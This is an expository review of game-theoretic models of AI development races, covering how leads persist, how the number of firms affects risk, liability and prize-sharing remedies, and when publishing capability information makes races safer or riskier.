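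Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests that governments' estimates of C are rising, but it can't show whether they are nearer to 1 or to 10.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

A leader can also use its lead to bargain for the laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states that pay for research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Until then, both states profit from ordinary discoveries, and the leader earns more from a discovery when the laggard doesn't have it.

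Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to the equilibrium without cooperation, which may be a full race. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also less frequent, since only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tested.

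The deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the loss from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share because it would probably win anyway. Both accept the deal only when the gap is two. When the loss is no larger than the gain, the leader refuses at every gap, so in this example a larger loss makes cooperation possible.

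A developer far behind the leader drops out even without a deal if ordinary discoveries bring in little, but if they bring in too much, no deal is possible however large the lead.

Paying the laggard not to race can fail even when sharing would work. If the laggard accepts money and does no research, the gap grows until the leader no longer fears a race and stops paying. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before the payments end, so the leader has no reason to begin paying. Sharing keeps the laggard able to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

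Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This happens when the laggard would gain little by cheating, because transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are likely or severe.

The historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states were close enough to building a bomb to have bargaining power, and they insisted on this access. Yet some research finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. Security guarantees from allies also discouraged proliferation, so the treaty's record doesn't show what effect sharing had on its own.

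### Whether a lead lasts

Roussel and colleagues take the winner's advantage as given. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, instead asks when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence would grow into lasting economic dominance. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have.

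When hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the core of the model:

change in technology lead = a × deployment lead − f × technology lead

change in deployment lead = b × technology lead − g × deployment lead

f and g are the rates at which each lead fades as the follower copies and catches up. The learning rate a is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and b is how strongly better technology widens its use.

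For a given technology lead, the deployment lead settles at b/g times its size. That deployment lead then adds ab/g times the technology lead to the growth of the technology lead, while copying takes away f times as much. The lead therefore grows if

ab > fg.

If f and g are both 0.2 a year, an economy with a and b at 0.1 loses its lead. With a and b at 0.3, the lead eventually grows by about 10 percent a year, even though each part of it would fade on its own. If better AI speeds up AI research so much that f is negative, the lead grows regardless of deployment. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also keep its lead by spending its extra income on hardware.

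Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. In 20 to 24 percent of them the gap closed over time, whether the head start lasted 3 months or 24. A longer head start mainly affected how much the gap grew in the rest. When investment responded quickly, the share of simulations in which the leader became 100 times richer within 20 years rose from 46 percent with a 3-month head start to 62 percent with a 24-month one.

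Much of this result comes from the chosen ranges. The rate at which a technology lead reinforces itself was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive rate makes the lead grow, and about five draws in eight were positive. The percentages reflect Sytsma's assumptions and are not estimates of the probability that a real lead will last.

The source of the growth also affects whether a follower can stop it. Sytsma tested strong restrictions on the leader's technology, hardware and investment, imposed once the leader was five times richer. These restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it.

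### Safety or more speed

Sytsma's model contains no disasters, but it is relevant to how a leader would use its lead. In the founding model, a leader gains nothing from winning by a wider margin, so it can trade all its spare capability for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn more the further ahead they are, so caution reduces their income even when no rival is about to overtake them.

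The founding model can include this by making a safe win worth 1 + vM, where M is the winning margin and v is the value of each unit of it. Let enmity be 1, so the runner-up takes no precautions. A leader with a lead of Δ and a safety level of s wins by Δ − s, and its expected payoff is

s × [1 + v(Δ − s)].

The leader's best level of safety is s = Δ/2 + 1/(2v), where Δ is its lead, unless that is more than Δ, in which case the leader uses its whole lead for safety. With a lead of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6 as long as v is below about 1.7. If v is 4, its safety falls to 0.425, and it keeps the rest of its lead as a margin.

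If leads compound, as in Sytsma's growing cases, v is likely to be high, which gives the leader more reason to choose speed. But the leader in this example always uses at least half its lead for safety, however high v is, because a disaster would also destroy the value of the margin. This protection is weaker if the leader earns profits during the race, because it keeps those profits even if a disaster follows.

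## More teams, and why they race at a loss

In the founding model, the leading team's average lead shrinks as more teams race, from µ/3 with two teams to µ/11 with ten. When capabilities are public, a smaller lead gives the leader less room to take care, so the risk rises with every team that joins. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

| µ | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
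|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 10 | 60% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 4 | 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

When teams know nothing, a small cut in safety is as likely to change the winner among ten teams as among two. But with ten teams, the cut does less expected harm to the team making it, because that team would have won anyway in only one race in ten instead of one in two.

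In the middle case, where teams know only their own capability, more rivals affect safety in two opposing ways. Each team becomes less careful. At an enmity of 0.5, a team needs a capability of 1.5 to reach full safety against one rival and 3 against four. But the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and more capable teams take more care.

At a µ of 2, the loss of care matters more, and going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent. At a µ of 4, the same change lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. The winner falls short of full safety more often, in 24 percent of races instead of 14 percent, but its average shortfall in those races halves, from a third to a sixth. The risk is lowest with four teams, at about 3 percent, and rises to 34 percent with ten.

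Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

The formulas treat a merger as if one team disappeared, but a real merger pools staff and computing power. If the leader absorbs its closest rival, its lead may grow by more than the formulas imply. If the second and third teams combine, they might catch the leader.

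The formulas also leave out accidents at losing teams, which are another reason to want fewer projects. If ten projects each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the founding model, each new team adds its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also ask what happens when more firms share the same resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. They find that splitting a fixed pool among more firms moves resources towards speed, which raises total speed and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives.

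A simpler example has the same main features as their model. Suppose n firms have equal resources, and each puts a share q into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of finishing first is proportional to its spending on speed, and if it finishes first, its AI causes a disaster with probability q. A safe win is worth V to the winner and nothing to the others. If there is a disaster, every firm loses D.

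If all its rivals choose q, a firm that chooses x expects a payoff of

U = [x(1 − x)V − x²D − (n − 1)q²D] / [x + (n − 1)q].

This is highest when

x = (V − U) / [2(V + D)].

A firm with poor prospects in the race, meaning a low U, therefore spends more on speed. Extra speed makes the firm more likely to finish now, with a riskier AI, and it gives up less by doing so if it expected little from the rest of the race. More rivals worsen each firm's prospects, because each is less likely to win. When all firms make the same choice, the share is

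q = (n − 1)V / [(2n − 1)V + nD].

The table uses V = 2 and D = 1.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 |
| 5 | 35% | −0.09 |
| 8 | 37% | −0.21 |

In the example, risk depends on the share of a firm's resources that goes to safety. If risk depended on the amount instead, adding firms would do more damage. With eight firms splitting the pool, each would have a quarter of the resources it would have with two, and they might all spend their safety budgets on the same problems.

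The fixed pool is a strong assumption, since a new entrant may bring in new investors and build its own data centres. In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power, and adding labs can still make each one race harder, though not under every assumption about the hazard.

### The critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race even though their expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive.

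In the example, the payoff reaches zero when

n = 2 + V/D,

which is four firms. With eight, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI, but none gains by leaving. A firm that stays in expects to lose 0.21. If it quits, the other seven carry on with a 36 percent risk of disaster, and it expects to lose 0.36. Dziuda gives this reason in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

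A worse disaster lowers the critical number. If D rises from 1 to 2, the payoff reaches zero with three firms instead of four. Firms also become more careful, and the risk with four firms falls from 33 to 27 percent, so a race can become safer while becoming less worthwhile.

The result holds only if the prize goes mainly to the winner and a disaster also harms firms outside the race. If a firm could escape the harm by leaving, it would have no reason to stay in a race it expected to lose money on.

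Bueno de Mesquita argues that this helps to explain why AI companies ask governments to regulate them while investing billions in development. A rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In September, OpenAI was looking for someone to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). But a company might also want rules that it can meet more easily than new competitors can, so a request for regulation doesn't show that the firm believes it is racing at a loss.

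### When more resources make firms safer

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is below the critical market size, and raises it above that size. According to UChicago Harris, when there are few firms, extra resources can leave room for both safety and new capability.

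The example produces the same switch if firms discount future payoffs, say by about 10 percent a year. More resources bring the finish closer, so U is discounted less. With few firms, U is positive, so less discounting raises it and firms spend a smaller share on speed. With many firms, U is negative, meaning firms expect a loss, so less discounting lowers it and firms spend a larger share on speed.

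Suppose each firm gets five times the resources, so that a firm putting everything into speed would expect to finish in one year instead of five. With two firms, the risk falls from 30 to 27 percent. With four it stays at 33 percent, and with eight it rises from 36.2 to 36.7 percent. The increase is tiny in this example, so the more robust conclusion is that limiting computing power could backfire when only a few firms are competing.

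Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. But the critical number of competitors depends on V and D, which nobody can observe. In the example, a regulator that thinks a disaster is as bad as the prize is good would put the critical number at three, while one that thinks the disaster is only a quarter as bad would put it at six.

### Commitment and a public project

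Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by committing to slower, safer development, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. In the example with two firms, suppose one commits to spending 15 percent on speed instead of 25. The other's best response is to cut its own share to 21 percent, since losing to a careful rival is less dangerous. The risk falls to about 19 percent, and the payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.52 for the firm that made the commitment and to 0.74 for its rival.

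With eight firms, committing to a lower share hardly works, because one firm's conduct makes little difference to the prospects of the other seven. If one firm commits to 20 percent, the others cut their shares only from 36.8 to 36.4 percent, and the committed firm's expected loss grows from 0.21 to 0.24.

The fourth policy is a public project that puts safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, it could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. The second benefit is not guaranteed. Suppose a public project joins four firms in the example, has the same resources as each firm, and spends only 10 percent of them on speed. The risk falls from 33 to 32 percent because the project sometimes wins, but the firms don't slow down, since they have another rival. They might slow down if the project promised to share its benefits with them, because losing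 to it would then be less bad.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that these policies can improve welfare in some environments. A merger or a cap on the number of firms may also reduce ordinary competition on price and quality, which the example leaves out.

### A disaster that drops out of the comparison

In the models above, developers are more careful when a disaster would do more harm. But Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster may not affect the decision to deploy.

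Two players are each able to deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developer intended, and it is then worth V. The follower gets a share S of that value and the leader gets the rest. If the AI is misaligned, both players lose D. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

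Each player would rather lead than follow if the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels, and leading is better when

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

For deployment to be profitable in itself, the leader's payoff must also be above zero, which requires

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. A player there deploys at an expected loss because following would be worse. Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. A player prefers leading to following once V passes 12.5, but deployment is profitable only above 37.5. If V is 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects to lose 190 and the follower 200. A larger disaster therefore widens the region, because it raises the profitability threshold, here to 262.5, but leaves the advantage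 of leading at 10.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There, a country that doesn't strike first survives as long as its rival doesn't strike either, so the harm from war counts only against striking, and a more harmful war makes a first strike less attractive.

The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. The follower's payoff is what a player gets when its rival deploys at the same moment with an equally dangerous AI. Tan defends this assumption on the grounds that the race is already under way, so each player takes its rival's acceleration as given. But in Abraham and colleagues' game, the players choose before the race begins, and the prospect of a severe enough disaster can keep them all careful.

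Suppose instead that the rival might hold back, and that both players in the example can wait until π reaches 0.95, after which each has an even chance of being the leader. With V at 25 and D at 100, waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys immediately is below 54 percent. Raising D to 1,000 raises that threshold to 94 percent. The size of the disaster now matters a great deal, and a larger one favours restraint. Tan's result holds only if a player is nearly certain that its rival won't wait.

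Having more players makes it more likely that at least one rival deploys. Tan points out that the disaster also cancels out with more than two players, since all of them bear it. In the modified example with D at 100, suppose each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of deploying immediately. With four rivals, the chance that at least one deploys is 34 percent, and waiting is still better. With nine rivals, the chance is 61 percent, and deploying is better, even though each rival is no more likely to deploy than before.

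### Warning shots and liability

Some researchers hope that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would persuade developers to slow down. Tan argues that a warning shot would change little unless it also changed the payoffs. If an accident convinces both players that D is larger than they thought, the comparison between leading and following stays the same.

It could even speed up the race. Suppose a player believes its own AI would be aligned with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Leading then brings a further gain of 0.1 × D, because it prevents the more dangerous deployment. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It raises the advantage of leading from 10 to 20 when D is 100, and to 110 when D is 1,000. If both players believe they are the safer one, both have this reason to hurry.

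But after an accident, the players might also conclude that alignment is harder than they thought. In Tan's formula, a lower π raises the threshold for leading. If the players' shared estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.3 in the example, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 33, and neither player would deploy at a value of 25. Tan's claim is about accidents that change beliefs about how large a disaster would be, but not how likely it is.

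Tan's first remedy is a penalty that falls only on the player that deploys unsafe AI. Because the follower doesn't pay it, the penalty doesn't cancel out. A penalty of 2D makes the leader bear both players' losses, so it deploys only when their combined expected payoff is positive. In the example, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. A smaller penalty would also help, and any penalty above 50 would stop deployment at a value of 25.

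Nobody could pay such a penalty after an existential disaster, and Tan accepts that no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin beforehand. Tan therefore sees the rule mainly as a guide for severe but survivable accidents. Developers would deposit money with an independent custodian and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

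A deposit that a developer is certain to lose can be much smaller than the penalty in Tan's formula, which the leader pays only if the AI is misaligned. In the example, a certain loss of 40 has the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. The deposit scheme depends on whether certifiers can recognise a dangerous system and whether governments can enforce the rule against a developer that expects to dominate everyone else.

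The second remedy is to share the prize, as in the windfall clause. Giving the follower a share of 0.4 in the example also raises the threshold for leading to 62.5. The follower's required share increases with D but never exceeds one half, because no team gains by being first when the prize is split equally.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a third party that would arrange for labs to share computing power and data, and charge a fee set to cover the extra risk from the resulting faster progress. Labs that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals. The paper proves that the suicide region closes in finite time, but the proof assumes that direct deals between labs are expensive and that the gains from sharing are well above the fee. The matchmaker would also have to start operating before capabilities advanced too quickly.

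### The case for more competition

The founding model leaves out commercial reasons for safety, which may grow stronger with more rivals because dissatisfied customers have more alternatives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident. But it also argues that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

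The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more weight to the pressure for speed. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over time. Market pressure to prevent harm is also weaker when the victims are not customers, such as people depicted in fake intimate images.

These arguments suggest that the effect of adding a firm depends on the type of harm. A fifth chatbot company might reduce everyday errors but make every company less willing to delay a model for a test that customers will never notice.

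Having fewer firms could also create a new problem if governments merged them to win an international race. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* considers merging Western development into a single effort. That might make it harder for China to steal the models, but it might also lead China to try harder. And if the merger was meant to beat China, the United States might find it politically harder to pause at a crucial moment, even with a larger lead than it would otherwise have had.

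## What teams know about each other's progress

In the founding model, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the example with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk rises from 0 to 33 percent when each team knows its own capability, and to 42 percent when both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true. The teams' average payoff also falls, from 0.50 to 0.33 and then to 0.29.

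### Why knowledge leads to risk

A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, expects to win half the time, so it has reason to take precautions. If it learns that its capability is only 0.2, it would win about one race in ten by being careful. It has little to lose, so it cuts its safety to 0.1. Slightly stronger teams then cut their own safety to stay ahead of it, and stronger teams respond to them. Even a team with a capability of 1.8 ends up at 0.9 instead of full safety.

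Both teams would be better off if neither knew its own capability, but each has an incentive to find out. Suppose one team secretly measures its capability while its rival knows nothing and takes full care. The informed team cuts safety only when it turns out to be weak, which raises its average payoff from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers its rival's to 0.44. The rival has the same incentive, and if both teams measure their capability, they get 0.33 each.

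When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races rather than weak teams. If each team instead knows only its own capability, then with a µ of 10 and an enmity of 0.5, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, and it then wins only if its rival is weaker still. Both teams are below 1.5 in 2.25 percent of races. In those races the winner falls short of full safety by a third on average, so the overall risk of disaster is 0.75 percent.

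When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up's capability is within 0.5 of its own, however strong they both are. This happens in nearly 10 percent of races. In those races the leader falls short of full safety by about half on average, so the overall risk is 4.9 percent.

If µ doubles to 20, a close race becomes half as likely, and the risk with public information falls to 2.5 percent. With private information, a risky team can win only if both teams are weak. Each team is half as likely to be weak, so the risk falls by three quarters, to 0.19 percent. With n teams, all n must be weak, so for large µ the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ when capabilities are private, compared with 1/µ when they are public.

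In this model, strong teams lose the most when capabilities are public. In the example with a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1.8 expects a payoff of 0.81 if capabilities are private and 0.65 if they are public. It wins equally often in both cases. When capabilities are public, however, it gives up safety if its rival is close behind. It can't make up for this when its rival is weak, because its lead is then larger than it can use for safety. Teams with a capability of 1 or less expect the same payoff either way.

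### When public information is safer

Public information is safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if they are private. If enmity falls to 0.1, the risks are 19 and 70 percent. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. It is then 50 percent with enmity at 0.5 and 0 with enmity at 0.1.

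If the winner has capability x, its rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere below x, so the winner's average lead is x/2. Its average safety is therefore x/(2e) with public information and x/(1 + e) with private information, as long as neither reaches 1. These safety levels are equal at an enmity of 1, and public information gives more safety at any lower enmity. When enmity is low, the rival has little interest in winning, and a leader that can see the rival's capability can take full advantage of this to choose more safety. With private information, a team never sets its safety above its capability unless it is strong enough for full safety, so when the maximum capability µ is 0.5, no team's safety exceeds 0.5.

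The advantage disappears as µ rises, because more leaders have leads larger than they need for full safety. For two teams with an enmity below about 0.6, public information becomes the riskier of the two when

µ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e).

At an enmity of 0.5, public information becomes riskier once µ passes about 1.7. Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (1 + e) cubed instead of squared, which would put the threshold at 2.4. But the square follows from the founding model's formulas, and at a µ of 2 public information is already riskier, at 23 percent against 19.

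Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more knowledge when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it private when either is higher. Following this advice requires estimating both values, and a mistake could make the race more dangerous.

### Races the better team can lose

These risks are based on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the model, a higher score only improves a team's odds, and the decisiveness m determines by how much. When m is 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead has a 65 percent chance of winning, and one that is 0.5 ahead has a 95 percent chance. The uncertainty represents luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's summary of the work gives the example of graphite, which Enrico Fermi was the first to use to slow neutrons in a nuclear reaction, although Soviet scientists had already discovered that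 it would work.

If luck plays a large part in who wins, a small cut in safety improves a team's chances less. With a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, two teams that know nothing take full care until decisiveness, m, reaches nearly 5. Their risk climbs to 20 percent as the race becomes fully decisive. Uncertainty about the winner also helps in the pause-or-race game of Roussel and colleagues. With decisiveness at 10, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause if the loss from a catastrophe is 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Halving decisiveness to 5 lowers that threshold to 0.8 times.

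Emery-Xu and colleagues then ask what happens when capabilities become public, which can either raise or lower a team's safety. For example, in a fully decisive race with a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1.6 that can't see its rival's capability sets its safety at 0.8. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.2, it raises its safety to the maximum. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.5, it cuts its safety to 0.1.

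They argue that luck weakens the second effect more than the first. In a close public race, the runner-up takes enough risk to match the leader's score, so even a little luck makes a further cut in safety less likely to settle the result. When capabilities are private, the scores usually differ by more, so a little luck has less effect. With a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, they find that public information is safer than private until m reaches 6 and riskier above that. They conclude that making capabilities public is hazardous only in highly decisive races.

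This finding depends on the formula for teams that know only their own capability, which seems to overstate the risk when luck matters. When µ is close to zero, both teams are almost equally capable and know it, so private and public information are the same. At an enmity of 1, both teams should then settle at a safety level of 2/m, as two equal teams do when capabilities are public, but the formula for private information gives only about 1.4/m.

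Solving the game numerically with m at 4, µ still at 1.44 and enmity still at 0.9 gives a risk of about 24 percent with private information and 31 percent with public information. At these values, public information is still riskier in a moderately decisive race.

Decisiveness makes a much larger difference. With the same µ and enmity, the risk is at most about 3 percent when m is 2 and about 49 percent in a fully decisive race, whether capabilities are private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn policymakers about hype, because a government that wrongly believes progress is fast and certain may take risks that gain it little.

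### Evidence from past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to several Cold War cases, including the space race, their example of a close public contest. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans rushed to launch a satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January.

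Their example of danger under secrecy is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

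The missile case fits the model poorly. Teams in the model know their own capability and the correct probabilities for their rivals' capability, whereas the Americans were ahead but thought they were behind. They also kept building after they learned they were ahead. The buildup was also a contest to build more missiles, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race to be first with a new technology.

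The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that better information may come too late to restore caution. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. But the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, continued to take unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the race.

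### Accidents at losing teams

Information also matters when the loser's precautions count, with a weight of γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. If two teams know nothing and the race is fully decisive, each chooses

s = µ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (2e),

up to a maximum of 1. With a µ of 2 and equal weights, teams with an enmity of 1 settle at half safety, as before, but at an enmity of 0.5 both take full care. A team that benefits from a rival's safe win doesn't want to spoil it with an accident of its own.

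This concern also changes which teams take risks when each knows only its own capability. If enmity is below 1, weak teams become more careful, because their precautions now matter even when they lose. Fairly strong teams may then be the most dangerous. At high enmity, teams have less incentive to be careful when a rival shares the benefit, and this effect still outweighs the concern. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this effect with air pollution, where countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides because more of the sulphur harms the country that emits it.

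When capabilities are public, a leader can't protect itself by taking more care. In a fully decisive race with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the runner-up takes no precautions, and the leader sets its safety at the size of its lead. The risk is 42 percent if only the leader's precautions count and 71 percent if both teams' count equally.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to strong teams and less to weak ones, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. This advice assumes that both teams run their tests whatever happens. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard chooses when to deploy, and a desperate laggard can be the main danger.

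### Publishing capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including dangerous abilities such as finding ways to break into computer systems. Rivals can use published results to judge how close they are to each other, which can make a race riskier in the founding model. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading labs regularly publish their capabilities and still invest heavily in safety. They attribute this to the uncertainty of research, although labs also have commercial reasons to make their products safe. They tentatively favour disclosure in the early stages of a technology and warn against relying too heavily on any one formal model, including their own.

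An evaluation may also change how dangerous developers think the technology is. Suppose two teams with a µ of 2 know only their own capabilities, and their enmity is 1 because they think a disaster would be no worse than losing. If published results reveal only the two capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 33 to 42 percent. If the results also convince both teams that losing falls midway between a disaster and a safe win, enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk to 23 percent. Reassuring results could instead raise enmity and the risk.

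Governments and the public may learn more from published evaluations than rival labs do, since rivals can often judge a competitor's progress from their own work. Race models usually leave out governments and the public, although governments can impose rules on every developer.

What labs know about each other's progress also depends on what they publish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, but notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A lab could publish its results without explaining how to reproduce the most dangerous ones. Results can be misleading, though. The same document describes a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw that was discovered only after its release. Published tests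 may also miss a lab's strongest models because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, labs often have private capabilities ahead of their public ones.

### Secrecy and agreements

Armstrong and colleagues qualify their advice about keeping knowledge private, noting that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach. The causation may also run the other way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

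Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the size of a developer's lead would make a pause easier to sustain, though they haven't tested this. Uncertainty about whether a rival has stopped is more of a problem, as Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, the danger lasts until both firms have stopped, so a firm that stops first remains exposed and loses ground until its rival finds out and stops too.

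In one example, disaster arrives after one unit of time on average if the race continues. Firms gain a lot from being alive and safe, so if each knows that the other is rational, both eventually stop as long as detecting that a rival has stopped takes no more than 15 units on average. If detection takes longer, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

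If the firms distrust each other, they need to detect much faster whether the other has stopped. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. If detection takes less than about 0.6 units of time on average, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops and disaster is certain.

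Above 2.3 units, waiting for proof is too dangerous, and the two firms can stop together at an agreed time, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement to stop together without making monitoring fast enough for stopping first to be worthwhile.

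## Paying for safety in every generation

A leader that can easily stay ahead after taking a precaution once, as in the founding model, might lose its whole lead if it had to take the same precaution in every generation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful team advances 1 step a round and a careless team advances 1.5. If a careful leader starts 3 steps ahead of a careless rival, the rival gains half a step each round and draws level after six rounds. If the leader had to be careful in only one round, it would lose half a step once and stay 2.5 steps ahead.

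The leader could also mix careful and careless rounds. Its 3-step lead allows six careful rounds, regardless of the race's length. It can be careful throughout a race of six rounds, but in only a quarter of the rounds in a race of 24. In the founding model, a lead of at least e is enough for full safety. When each careful round uses up part of the lead, no fixed lead is enough for full safety in a very long race.

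Progress may also compound, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Suppose a careful team multiplies its capability by 1.20 in each generation and a careless team by 1.25. If they start level, the careless team is about 1.5 times as capable after ten generations. If the careful team starts with twice its rival's capability, it loses its lead after about 17 generations. A team that is careful in only one generation ends up just 4 percent behind a team that is always careless.

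This example assumes that precautions slow a team by the same proportion in every generation. The slowdown might shrink if safety knowledge carries forward, as in Gan's model, or grow if stronger systems need more precautions. The example also assumes that the rival is careless whatever the leader does.

### When rivals can answer each other

Developers that compete in every generation can punish each other for carelessness. Suppose the two labs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma play it once per generation, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later generation.

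Game theorists write T for the temptation to go fast alone (7.2), R for the reward for mutual care (6) and P for the punishment of a mutual race (4). Let δ be the weight a lab puts on a payoff one generation away, compared with the same payoff now. A lab that stays careful gets R in every generation, which is worth R/(1 − δ). A lab that goes fast gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good if

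δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, the threshold is 1.2/3.2, or 0.375. The weight δ reflects both a lab's patience and the chance that there will be another generation. If a lab values the next generation's payoff at 90 percent of today's and thinks the race has an 80 percent chance of continuing, δ is 0.72, which is above the threshold, so restraint can hold. But it isn't guaranteed, because going fast in every generation is also an equilibrium.

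Punishment deters less if it comes late. If a lab can go fast for k generations before its rival notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If δ is 0.72, restraint is sustainable with a delay of two generations but not three. Hidden capabilities have a similar effect in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

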